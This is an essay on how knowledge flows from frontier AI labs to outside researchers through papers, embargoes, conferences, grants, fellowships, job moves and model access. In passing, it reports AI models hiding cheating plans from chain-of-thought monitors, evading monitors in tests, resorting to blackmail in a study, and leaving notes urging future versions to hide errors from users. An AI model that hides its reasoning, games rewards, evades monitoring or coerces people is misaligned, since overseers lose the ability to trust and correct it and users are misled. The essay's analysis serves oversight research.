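Shlegeris would like someone to do a proper survey. The best people to ask are probably researchers who recently joined a lab, because they remember what they knew before. Someone who joined three months ago could say how many months of foresight her new knowledge gives her, and whether it would have made her drop her last project, without revealing any secrets. The survey should ask about safety, capabilities and algorithms separately, and about how many people at the labs the respondent knew before she joined. Otherwise the average would mix well-connected people like Shlegeris with students who had only read the papers.

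A survey still measures opinion. Labs could provide harder evidence by stating in each paper, system card or incident report when staff first had the main result. This would take little effort. OpenAI did something similar when it wrote that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. Without that date, nobody outside the company could have checked the seven-month gap before release. California's SB-53 already requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. A public summary of those reports that gave the date each model went into internal use would show how long labs use their models before releasing them.

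Measuring the labs' lead by the dates on published work would leave out whatever they never publish. Suppose a lab makes ten important findings in a year, publishes six after an average of two months and keeps the other four secret. Anyone who looked only at the papers would conclude that outsiders were two months behind. To correct for this, the lab would have to log every important finding at the time and let an auditor count how many were still secret a year or two later. The auditor could publish the count and the dates without revealing the findings.

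## What papers, conferences and private talk carry out of the labs

Papers are still the main way for outsiders to learn what a lab has found, and each lab decides what its staff may publish. Most of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from staff who talked to journalists, usually anonymously. Staff with a complaint are more likely to talk, so the rules may be less harsh than these accounts suggest.

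### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google has tightened its publication rules at least twice. Early in 2023 it decided that researchers could publish AI papers only after the company had used the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing the *Washington Post*. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former research scientists. According to Slashdot's summary, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI have to wait six months. Two people said that researchers often have to convince several colleagues before a paper can appear. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

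The foundation-model projects that Hao and colleagues surveyed lasted about five months on average, so an outside group could start and finish the same project during the six-month wait for DeepMind's paper. DeepMind's staff would know that the work was redundant, but the group would find out only after finishing it.

Former researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An Arabic summary, elbalad.news' *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, describes two papers. One suggested that Google's Gemini was less capable and less safe than GPT-4, and the other described security flaws in ChatGPT. A source close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block security research but delays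 publication to give others time to fix the flaws. That could justify delaying the ChatGPT paper, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind would hold back the Gemini comparison.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, repeats DeepMind's official reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers' careers through public information, found that DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's founder said that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

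These figures don't show that the rules made people leave. A ratio of hires to departures can fall just because a company hires less. The comparison also starts two years before the embargo became public, and rival labs were growing fast throughout. Five current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, shares in rivals that had not yet gone public, and low morale. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier in August that delayed models and a dispute over defence contracts were also causing tension.

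The destinations fit those reasons better than a wish to publish. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI keep their main training methods secret. Someone who left mainly to publish freely would more likely choose a university, though Nolan gives no figure for universities. A better test would be whether the rules made staff who used to publish a lot more likely to leave than staff who seldom did.

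Google was due to finish moving 90 people who assess the risks of its models from DeepMind to its lobbying and public policy department in September 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Several of them feared losing their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said the company would still support outside publication. Outsiders could check this by comparing how often the team publishes results that embarrass Google before and after the move.

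### What staff say about OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI staff have given conflicting accounts of the company. Tom Cunningham, an economist, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that his team was drifting from real research towards acting as the company's propaganda arm. Landymore, relaying a December 2025 *Wired* report in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, writes that at least two members of the economic research team left partly out of frustration over this. Shortly after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should still talk about "hard subjects". He added that because the company puts AI into the world, it should also build solutions and not just publish research on the problems.

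The two accounts can be reconciled. A company that prefers to publish a problem together with its solution will publish fewer unsolved problems, even if nobody intends to hide anything. This policy serves outside researchers poorly, because they most need to hear about unsolved problems. But Cunningham's complaint was about the economic effects of AI, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats technical findings.

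By one account, OpenAI's research on existential risks meets internal pushback; by another, the company publishes most of it. Both could be right if most papers are approved easily and a few awkward ones aren't.

The fullest staff account of Anthropic's policy is still Carlini's favourable one, which he wrote before he started there. Published complaints from Anthropic's staff are harder to find. That may be because the policy works as he described, or because few people are free to complain. Anthropic hired 22 research and engineering staff in 2025 for each one who left, according to Zeki figures reported by Nolan, so it has few former employees. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* raised a different doubt in October 2026, when it reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic disputes that this describes all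 its discussions.

### Why counting papers doesn't settle it

Companies still publish a great deal of research, though journalists often write that the labs have gone quiet. For 2022 to 2024, Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers on foundation models from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies, or about eight papers per academic institution and nearly nine per company. Google and Microsoft had more papers than any university. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* said in January 2026 that companies now withhold research they might once have shared, and that this slows the exchange of ideas.

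The counts add up to more than the 5,889 accepted papers in the study, so they seem to include rejected papers that the researchers had collected for comparison. Hao and colleagues assigned each paper to the first institution listed for its senior author, so a project that Google staff mostly carried out could count as academic if a professor supervised it. Most of the 163 companies are not frontier labs.

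Even a perfect count of papers wouldn't show whether labs disclose their bottlenecks. One lab might publish 50 papers on small improvements and nothing about the fault that keeps ruining its largest training runs, while another publishes a single page describing the same fault. The first lab would look 50 times as open by that count, but an outside researcher would learn far more from the second.

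Embargoes also barely show up in yearly paper counts. If a lab that finishes 100 papers a year starts holding each one for six months, it publishes about 50 in the first year and 100 in each later year, even though outsiders still get every paper six months late. The data end in 2024, before the *Financial Times* reported DeepMind's rules. It would be more useful to take a problem that later proved important and find out when outsiders could first have read about it.

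### A warning about written reasoning

One such problem is that a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, may stop being a reliable guide to what the model does. Developers often use a second model to check this reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

In March 2025, OpenAI published an early warning to other developers against penalising models for writing down plans to cheat. Its researchers had caught a model cheating on programming tasks because it wrote down its plan. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and often went on cheating. The disclosure was useful because everyone could learn from it that an obvious remedy makes the problem harder to see.

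In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several outside organisations published a joint position paper arguing that reading a model's chain of thought was valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled a year later. They listed new model designs among the things that could end the practice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author.

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure part of the danger. Their paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without any readable intermediate step. Suppose a model can take at most 10 steps of reasoning before it has to write something down. On a problem that needs 100 steps in a row, it must write at least nine notes, which a monitor can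 read. If a new design allows 50 steps, one note may be enough. The measure sets an upper limit on how much a model could work out unseen, and a model may hide much less.

Redwood Research, the non-profit where Shlegeris works, then built on this warning from inside the labs. It turned the definition into a more specific and practical measure, and proposed that AI companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow. But applying the measure to a frontier model requires facts about the model's design, which labs usually keep secret.

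OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the model's card, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol appeared at most output lengths. OpenAI also said in its safety overview that Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text, and judged it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

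Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run the same part of the network several times before producing the next piece of text. According to Fortune (2026), the safety experts who objected feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further. They weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Later that month, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of DeepMind argued that the loss of readable reasoning was not inevitable. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that they suggested limiting opaque serial depth, or making developers prove that they can monitor a less transparent model equally well.

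The general warning therefore reached outsiders about 18 months before Astra did, which is early for this field. Outsiders couldn't learn from the papers that OpenAI was about to release a model with much less readable reasoning. OpenAI's staff had measured this, so they must have known it before September, but OpenAI has not said when they first knew. A student building a chain-of-thought monitor in the summer of 2026 could have read that her method might fail one day, but not that it already worked less well on the next leading model.

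Labs were probably more willing to share this warning than most. A lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable may fall behind a competitor that adopts a more efficient design, so each lab benefits if the others heed the warning too. A lab has no such reason to publish a problem that only slows its own training.

### What people say in person

Labs seldom say in a paper whether they still use the method it describes. Someone who meets an author at a conference can ask, and may hear that the team dropped the method months ago because it stopped helping on larger models. The author can explain this in one sentence without giving away much, but would probably never write a paper about it.

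Private talk can also reveal which work a lab's staff think matters most. Ten papers from one lab may look equally important in a list of publications, but a visitor who spends an evening with the staff may learn which ones they argue about. That could help her choose a research topic more than any of the papers would.

An academic who hears about lab work in private conversation can't check what she hears. If she hears only that a method failed, and not that the team used poor data, she may drop a good idea. The news may also be out of date or third-hand. Lab staff also have reason to be careful about what they say. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a short Russian summary of an Axios report. The summary doesn't describe what the three did,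 but colleagues who hear of such dismissals will probably say less in private.

Contracts can also silence people after they leave. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, who had just resigned from Google DeepMind, posted a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. In November Google said it had recently removed the lifelong part for new hires, but existing contracts did not change. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest. That protection probably would not cover a remark that Gemini handles some task badly, though the remark might well count as criticism under the clause. Outside researchers want this sort of negative result.

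Personal ties affect who learns what is happening inside the labs. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger visited OpenAI in January 2026 at the invitation of Alex Lupsasca, a former student who worked there. Strominger brought a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, on which he and his collaborators were stuck. The public model, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro, proposed an answer, and an unreleased model that could work for 12 hours at a time proved it. The physicists spent a week checking the proof and then published it, which made the result available to everyone. But only they had seen what the unreleased model could do with a hard problem, and a physicist without a former student at OpenAI would not have received such an invitation.

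Many meetings are also hard to follow from outside. The Aspen Center for Physics held a workshop in January 2026 with no recordings or remote viewing, apart from one public lecture for a general audience. The Santa Fe Institute's *AI and multi-scale human intelligence*, a workshop for people from AI companies, universities, regulators and civil society, was closed to the public. OpenAI and IPAM, a UCLA institute, held a day of talks in March 2026. IPAM's *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* (2026) described it as a meeting of "leading" mathematicians, physicists and AI researchers. Doctoral students and people who can't afford the trip or get a visa are the most likely to miss such events, and they also have the fewest friends at the labs.

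People speak more freely when nobody is recording them, and a written summary without names can preserve some of that freedom while still informing outsiders. In December 2025, physicists at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara discussed AI's effect on their field. *Discussion summary* (2026) made their opinions available to other groups almost five months later, which is slow for news about AI but much better than publishing nothing.

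### Ideas that academics keep from the labs

Another KITP meeting on AI and physics, held in October 2026, shows how mistrust can stop knowledge moving in either direction. The main source is Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who blogs about theoretical physics. He reported in *OpenAI Conference at KITP* that all six organisers were working for OpenAI, one as an employee and five, including Strominger, as visiting scientists. One of them said in his introduction that the meeting was "not an OpenAI program".

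The institute recorded two group panels but none of the six group sessions labelled "discussion", including those on relations between physicists and the labs. The introduction attributed this to KITP's policy. Woit looked through the institute's ten previous conferences and found several discussions, all with video. KITP has posted videos of many talks on machine learning and physics, though talks are less sensitive than discussions.

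OpenAI had unpublished results of its own that week. Its models had produced a proof about the theories that describe the forces between particles on 9 September, but the company didn't announce it until 26 October, the Monday after the meeting ended. OpenAI explained that the work was long and complex, so it had waited to put the proof into a form that a computer can check, which it finished doing for the first theory on 16 October. That is a good reason for most of the delay. But according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, another of Woit's posts, even then OpenAI released little beyond a press release and gave the details to a small group of physicists. A group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releasing results urged it to publish them immediately. Woit presumes that the organisers knew of the proof during the meeting, but he offers no evidence.

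In November he reported that academics were also keeping ideas from the labs. Some of the workshop's panels had been "academics only", he wrote, because many participants feared that people connected to the labs would take their ideas and develop them with better models and more computing power. He had also heard that a small group of US theorists had formed at the workshop to seek preferred access to the labs' models, and that it planned to admit more people later.

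This is one blogger's secondhand report, and someone who was at the workshop would need to confirm it. Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI's role in physics. He also didn't explain how the rule applied to the organisers, who were academics connected to a lab.

The fear is reasonable. In a public challenge, the physicist Matt von Hippel named several calculations that an AI would have to do to impress people in his old field. Staff at Anthropic took one of them up, and *Some HEP-TH News*, also by Woit, says that their model Claude completed it for one or two thousand dollars using known methods. On 1 September 2026 they sent the result to an academic expert, who validated it. Von Hippel had invited the attempt, and an academic could have afforded it. But a doctoral student who had spent two years on the same calculation would have been beaten to the result, and next time she might not tell anyone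 what she was working on.

Academics who only shut lab staff out of a few panels can still share ideas with each other. But someone who stops giving early talks or posting drafts for fear of the labs also hides the work from every other university, including the groups least able to learn of it privately.

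## What grants, mentorship and job moves carry

Researchers who aren't invited to the private workshops can still read calls for proposals, which list problems that funders will pay outsiders to work on. When lab staff help write a call, outsiders can tell roughly where the staff are stuck, even if the reasons stay private. For example, if a lab's monitors keep failing in a way that its staff aren't allowed to describe, the staff can still put "better monitors for long tasks" in a call, and a careful reader will suspect that the existing ones aren't good enough.

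A reader can also guess wrong about why a problem is on the list. The lab may be stuck on it, it may suit a university's budget, or the person who wrote the list may have always liked it.

### OpenAI's Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on how people can steer and trust AI systems much smarter than themselves. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was OpenAI's partner in the programme. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half of it for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants needed no experience in the field, and OpenAI promised an answer within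 four weeks of the deadline.

OpenAI explained in the call that labs trained their models on people's judgements of the answers, but nobody can reliably judge a million lines of very complicated code. It therefore asked for work on scalable oversight, the inner workings of models, and weak-to-strong generalisation (what happens when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model). It also listed honesty, the reliability of written reasoning, resistance to attack, and better tests.

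Outsiders learned most about weak-to-strong generalisation, because OpenAI launched the grants with a paper and open-source code on the subject. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the human supervisor. For example, GPT-2 labels a set of questions, with some mistakes, and researchers train GPT-4 on those labels. They compare GPT-4's answers with the correct ones to see whether it copied GPT-2's mistakes or did better than GPT-2. A university group can run the same experiment on two smaller models. OpenAI said its set-up differed in some ways from the real problem and invited others to fix those differences.

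OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. According to Fortune (2024), about six people familiar with the team's work said it got far less. Anyone who read the call in December had good reason to think OpenAI was putting enormous resources into these problems, and might sensibly have worked on something else. Knowing how much computing power the team actually received would have helped such a reader more than another topic on the list.

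The budget became public in May 2024, when the team was already breaking up. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI said it was moving the team's work into its other research teams (Axios, *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in *Superalignment Fast Grants* that he was excited to have made the programme happen, had already gone. OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking (Fortune, 2024). Collin Burns, who had presented the weak-to-strong work to outsiders, had also left by August.

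The grants continued after the team ended. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced one that November and put the acceptance rate below 2%, which means more than 50 applications for each grant. The money funded a doctoral student's own research agenda on the inner workings of language models, so he might have done much the same work without OpenAI's list. The call's effect on rejected applicants may matter more. Most of them had presumably read the list and planned a project to fit it, and if even a tenth went ahead with other money, they would outnumber the winners about five to one.

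### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a larger programme, the Alignment Project. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some came with cloud computing.

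AISI's researchers and their collaborators shaped the list of problems. They chose areas they thought AI safety researchers underrated, and warned that the longest entries reflected what AISI's teams had worked on rather than what mattered most. They also referred applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. AISI sorted the problems by academic discipline. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement* (2025), the French version of a related Canadian call, lists eleven areas, including cryptography, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science.

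The sorting matters because people need some background before they can use outside knowledge, a problem Cohen and Levinthal described. A psychologist may not know what to do with "scalable oversight". UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* explains that models learn from people's judgements, that people have limited attention and systematic biases, and that the resulting errors get into the training. The research question is then how to design an evaluation process that reduces those errors. A psychologist can start on that question without having trained a model.

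AISI's announcement describes three of the funded projects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped develop makes training results easier to predict. Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, will work on an AI system designed to be safe from the start.

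The economists are the best evidence that the programme brought in new people. LawZero already existed to do this kind of work, and Ganguli was among the recipients when Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended $15.7 million for alignment research in an earlier round. A grant to someone already in the field may let them do more, but it doesn't show that the list changed what they study.

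It is hard to say how much of the labs' knowledge gets into AISI's list. AISI has hired senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it can give grantees an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with. Those conversations may pass on more of that knowledge than the list does. The labs' funding also raises the worry about industry's influence on research agendas, although AISI oversees the selection of projects. OpenAI said that its contribution would not affect which projects won, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

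Grant programmes can also end before people have time to respond. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* said that applications would reopen that summer. By August, AISI thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had spent the spring recruiting a student to work on one of the listed problems would have had to look for funding elsewhere.

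### A list without a grant

In 2025 Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of research problems that came with no funding. Members of its Alignment Science team described problems they thought important, and the team then sorted them into categories. The team said it wanted to see many of the problems solved but had no capacity to work on them itself.

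That helps someone who avoids obvious problems because they assume a lab is already working on them. But the team also said it was working on some of the areas and didn't name them, so an outsider still can't tell how many people at Anthropic, if any, are working on a given problem.

Some entries are specific enough to reveal a bottleneck. One is about activation monitoring, which uses a simple classifier to check a model's internal state while it works for signs of misbehaviour, such as writing deliberately insecure code. Internal state may be harder for a model to disguise than output. But researchers need examples of the misbehaviour to train the classifier, and if the model hasn't produced any, they have to create them artificially. A classifier trained on artificial examples may miss real misbehaviour. Anthropic's team wrote that the method needed more research before developers could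 rely on it in products. A doctoral student can write a thesis testing whether a classifier trained on artificial examples detects misbehaviour that a model came up with by itself.

In another entry, the team proposes finding inputs on which a strong model behaves in ways a weaker one would not predict, and says that, as far as it knew, nobody had explored this. Researchers seldom learn from a paper that nobody has worked on a problem. The team may have missed earlier work, but a student can check for it in an afternoon.

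The list has little on failed attempts. It mentions signs that activation monitoring can work, but an outsider would also want to know which classifiers the team tried and on which models those classifiers stopped working.

### How mentorship works

A mentor can answer questions that a list leaves open. MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so each mentor has one or two fellows on average. Mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI and non-profits. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertised twelve weeks of work with a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, housing, and a research manager who helps keep the project on track.

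The Anthropic Fellows programme follows the same pattern inside a single company. It matches each fellow with a mentor and a project, which has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. The fellow spends several months on experiments, with direct guidance from the mentor. In the pilot, which began in March 2025, mentors led the projects and fellows were not Anthropic employees. The 2026 programme paid fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the computing money is enough to run eight of them day and night, twice as many chips as a typical academic can use at a time.

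Fellows mostly use open-weight models and the same paid services as any customer. This makes their work easier to publish, because their experiments contain little that Anthropic would need to hide. It also limits what they can learn firsthand, since they don't see the training data or the unreleased models.

A fellow mainly gets judgement from her mentor. Suppose she proposes to test a monitor on short coding tasks. Her mentor may know from internal work that such monitors fail on long tasks, and may not be free to say so. But he can tell her that long tasks would be more interesting. She changes the project and writes a better paper, but she never learns the reason for his advice, so she can't share it. Readers of the paper get the result without the reason for choosing the problem, so the advice helps them less than it helped her.

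Fellows in both programmes publish a lot. Anthropic says that over 80% of the fellows in its earlier cohorts produced papers. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* mentions a paper on AI agents resorting to blackmail, an awkward subject for a company that sells such agents. MATS counts more than 500 researchers and more than 200 papers so far. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed on after the main programme and reports that 75% had published something, though blog posts and code also counted.

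### Do fellowships inform the field or recruit from it?

Fellowships produce research for the field and recruit staff for the companies that run them, and Anthropic's programme recruits heavily. Over 35% of its past fellows joined Anthropic full-time. For every 100 fellows, the field gets 80 or more papers and the company gets at least 35 employees who have already worked with its staff for months. The programme is partly a way for Anthropic to assess potential hires. Built In reports that it now has separate tracks for machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, areas where any lab needs staff whether or not it cares about safety.

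Whether outsiders lose by this depends on what the 35 fellows would have done otherwise. Some would have joined a lab anyway, and the fellowship at least had them produce a paper first. Others might have become professors and taught students for decades.

MATS's alumni are more spread out. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of people from the first four programmes. Only 72 alumni (46%) answered, and 78% of them said they were working on AI alignment or control. People who have left a field are probably less likely to fill in its surveys. The share among all alumni would be about 36% if none of the others were doing such work, and about 90% if all of them were. A few alumni reported jobs on capabilities, including one on Anthropic's pretraining team.

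In the 2024 extension group, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and 33% were doing independent research. The independent researchers matter most for outside research, because they continue to use a mentor's judgement outside the lab. Five months is too short to know whether they could continue working independently. MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of that survey, warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and that their opinion of what MATS did for them isn't a controlled estimate.

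*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on the career profiles of more than 600 people, but it doesn't establish how many fellows would have entered the field without a fellowship, which is the most important question here. Its author couldn't think of a way to answer that from the profiles.

### What happens to publication after a move

The best data on careers cover AI researchers in general. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues matched scientific authors with US Census records of jobs and pay and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

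These figures rest on broad definitions. "Industry" in the study means any employer except universities, colleges and similar schools, so it includes hospitals and non-profit institutes as well as Google. A person counts as a researcher from their first paper onwards, even if they later become an ordinary software engineer. Industry's share of AI papers rose from 27% to 32%, much less than its share of researchers.

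Akcigit and colleagues studied how a move to industry affects publication. They compared university researchers who made that move between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who switched universities in the same year. This is better than a comparison with researchers who stayed put, because both groups had decided to change jobs. The two groups also had similar records in the years before they moved.

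Three years after moving to industry, academics were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group would suggest. They were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year and 6 points more likely to get a patent. The number of patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, since few academics had any before. Patents make inventions public, so some of this knowledge still got out, though seldom the kind a lab would rather keep secret.

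*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) finds a similar pattern in different data, the online career profiles of 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after joining Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM, researchers were publishing about 46% fewer AI papers than people who had taken tenure-track jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result. They are cautious about this number because researchers may publish more than usual just before they move in order to get hired. Movers also produced more of the most-cited AI papers after they joined these companies, so the loss of important work is probably smaller than the count suggests.

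Neither study shows how much of the fall in publishing is due to secrecy. A researcher may stop publishing because her employer forbids it or because she now spends her days on a product. Both studies also cover job moves made mostly before ChatGPT's release, and neither singles out OpenAI or Anthropic, so the effect of joining a frontier lab today could well be larger.

Publication also helps companies decide whom to hire. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar review scores but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.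 This complicates the case for using fellowships to strengthen outside research, since a programme that helps young people publish also makes them easier to recruit, even if no lab runs it.

### Moves in the other direction

About 70% of the researchers who left universities in Akcigit and colleagues' data were still in industry five years later. Many of the rest presumably went back, though some may have left the records altogether. Returning is expensive. In 2021 the best-paid 1% in industry earned at least $1.94 million a year, while the best-paid 1% at universities earned at least $392,000, both in 2015 dollars. More academics also earn part of their income from second jobs, which can spread knowledge between universities and companies without anyone leaving.

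Many job moves don't help outsiders at all, because the know-how goes to another company that keeps secrets. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic, and most of those who recently left Google DeepMind also went to rival labs. Their know-how reaches outsiders only if they then mentor someone or write something. Leike is now a possible mentor in Anthropic's fellowship, and Anthropic asks for work on weak-to-strong generalisation, the subject that his old team had tried to interest outsiders in.

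Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He later founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts of AI's development. Its researchers now mentor at MATS. A forecaster who has seen from inside how a lab sets priorities can use that experience for years without revealing any particular result.

The contracts that former lab employees signed can limit what they say. A confidentiality clause covers what they learned at work, and a clause against criticism can also cover their opinions. Andreas Kirsch published one such clause after leaving Google DeepMind. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a similar promise or risk losing shares they had already earned. In May 2024, after Vox reported the practice, OpenAI said it would end it.

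Trade-secret law applies even without such a contract. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can count as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because others don't know it. Knowledge of what failed can also qualify. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of long and costly research proving that a process won't work. Research that led a lab to abandon a training method fits that description well.

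The law lets people use their general skill and experience after they leave a job, and California, where most of the US labs are, won't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. So a former lab researcher who becomes a professor may use what she has learned about running experiments, but may not hand over the lab's data recipe. Much of what she knows falls between those two, and if she is cautious she won't talk about it. She can still tell her own students that a project looks unpromising, but students at other universities don't get that advice.

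A researcher who changes jobs keeps her sense of which results to trust, whatever her contract says. That judgment will stay useful longer than the specific facts she isn't allowed to repeat, which will go out of date.

### How to tell whether a programme changed what outsiders study

Funders usually count grants, papers and jobs. These figures would look just as good if every recipient had carried on with what they were already doing. Measuring what a programme changed requires comparing recipients with similar people who did not take part.

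AISI asked for 101 full proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, so the 41 that passed the first cut but received nothing could serve as a comparison group. Researchers could collect everything both groups published in the three years before and after the decision, and have experts judge, without knowing who got the money, whether each paper addressed a problem on the list. The funded proposals were presumably better on average, so the comparison should account for the reviewers' scores, as Miserocchi and colleagues did for the conference. With so few projects, it could reliably detect only a difference of almost 30 percentage points or more in the share of people who took up a listed problem.

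This would measure the effect of the money, but not of the list, which is harder to isolate because both groups had read it. One could count papers on the problems Anthropic listed in 2025, before and after the list came out, and compare the counts with those for similar problems it left out. The most useful problems to track are those the team believed nobody had explored, since later work on them is easier to trace to the list.

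For fellowships, the natural comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Mentors at MATS used to pick their own fellows, but the program began reviewing applications centrally in summer 2026, so it may now have scores that are comparable across the whole cohort. It could also ask every applicant what they would work on for the next two years if they didn't get in. The question has to come before the decision, because after three months with a mentor, fellows may not remember how much the mentor changed their plans.

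## What model access and outside evaluation reveal

Outside researchers learn from papers, grants and mentors only what someone inside a lab decided to share. A researcher who can run the model herself can also find things nobody told her, including faults the lab hasn't noticed. What she can find depends on how much access she has to the model, and in 2026 that access began to vary widely between users.

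### Six levels of access

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Outside researchers would learn more about this kind of concealment with each additional level of access to the model.

| Access | What the researcher can do | A question that becomes answerable |
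|---|---|---|
| Public product | Talk to the finished model like any other user | Does the model admit a mistake when someone asks about it? |
| Programming interface (API) | Have her own software send thousands of requests to one version | How often does it hide mistakes, and does one changed sentence in the instructions alter the rate? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on her own examples | If she trains it to admit mistakes in code, does it also admit them in other work? |
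| Internal activations | Read the numbers the model computes while it works | Does the model register a mistake that it never mentions? |
| Unreleased versions | Test models that are not on sale, and copies saved during training | When in training did the concealment begin? |
| Training records | See the data, the tasks and the rewards | Did the model score better when it hid its mistakes? |

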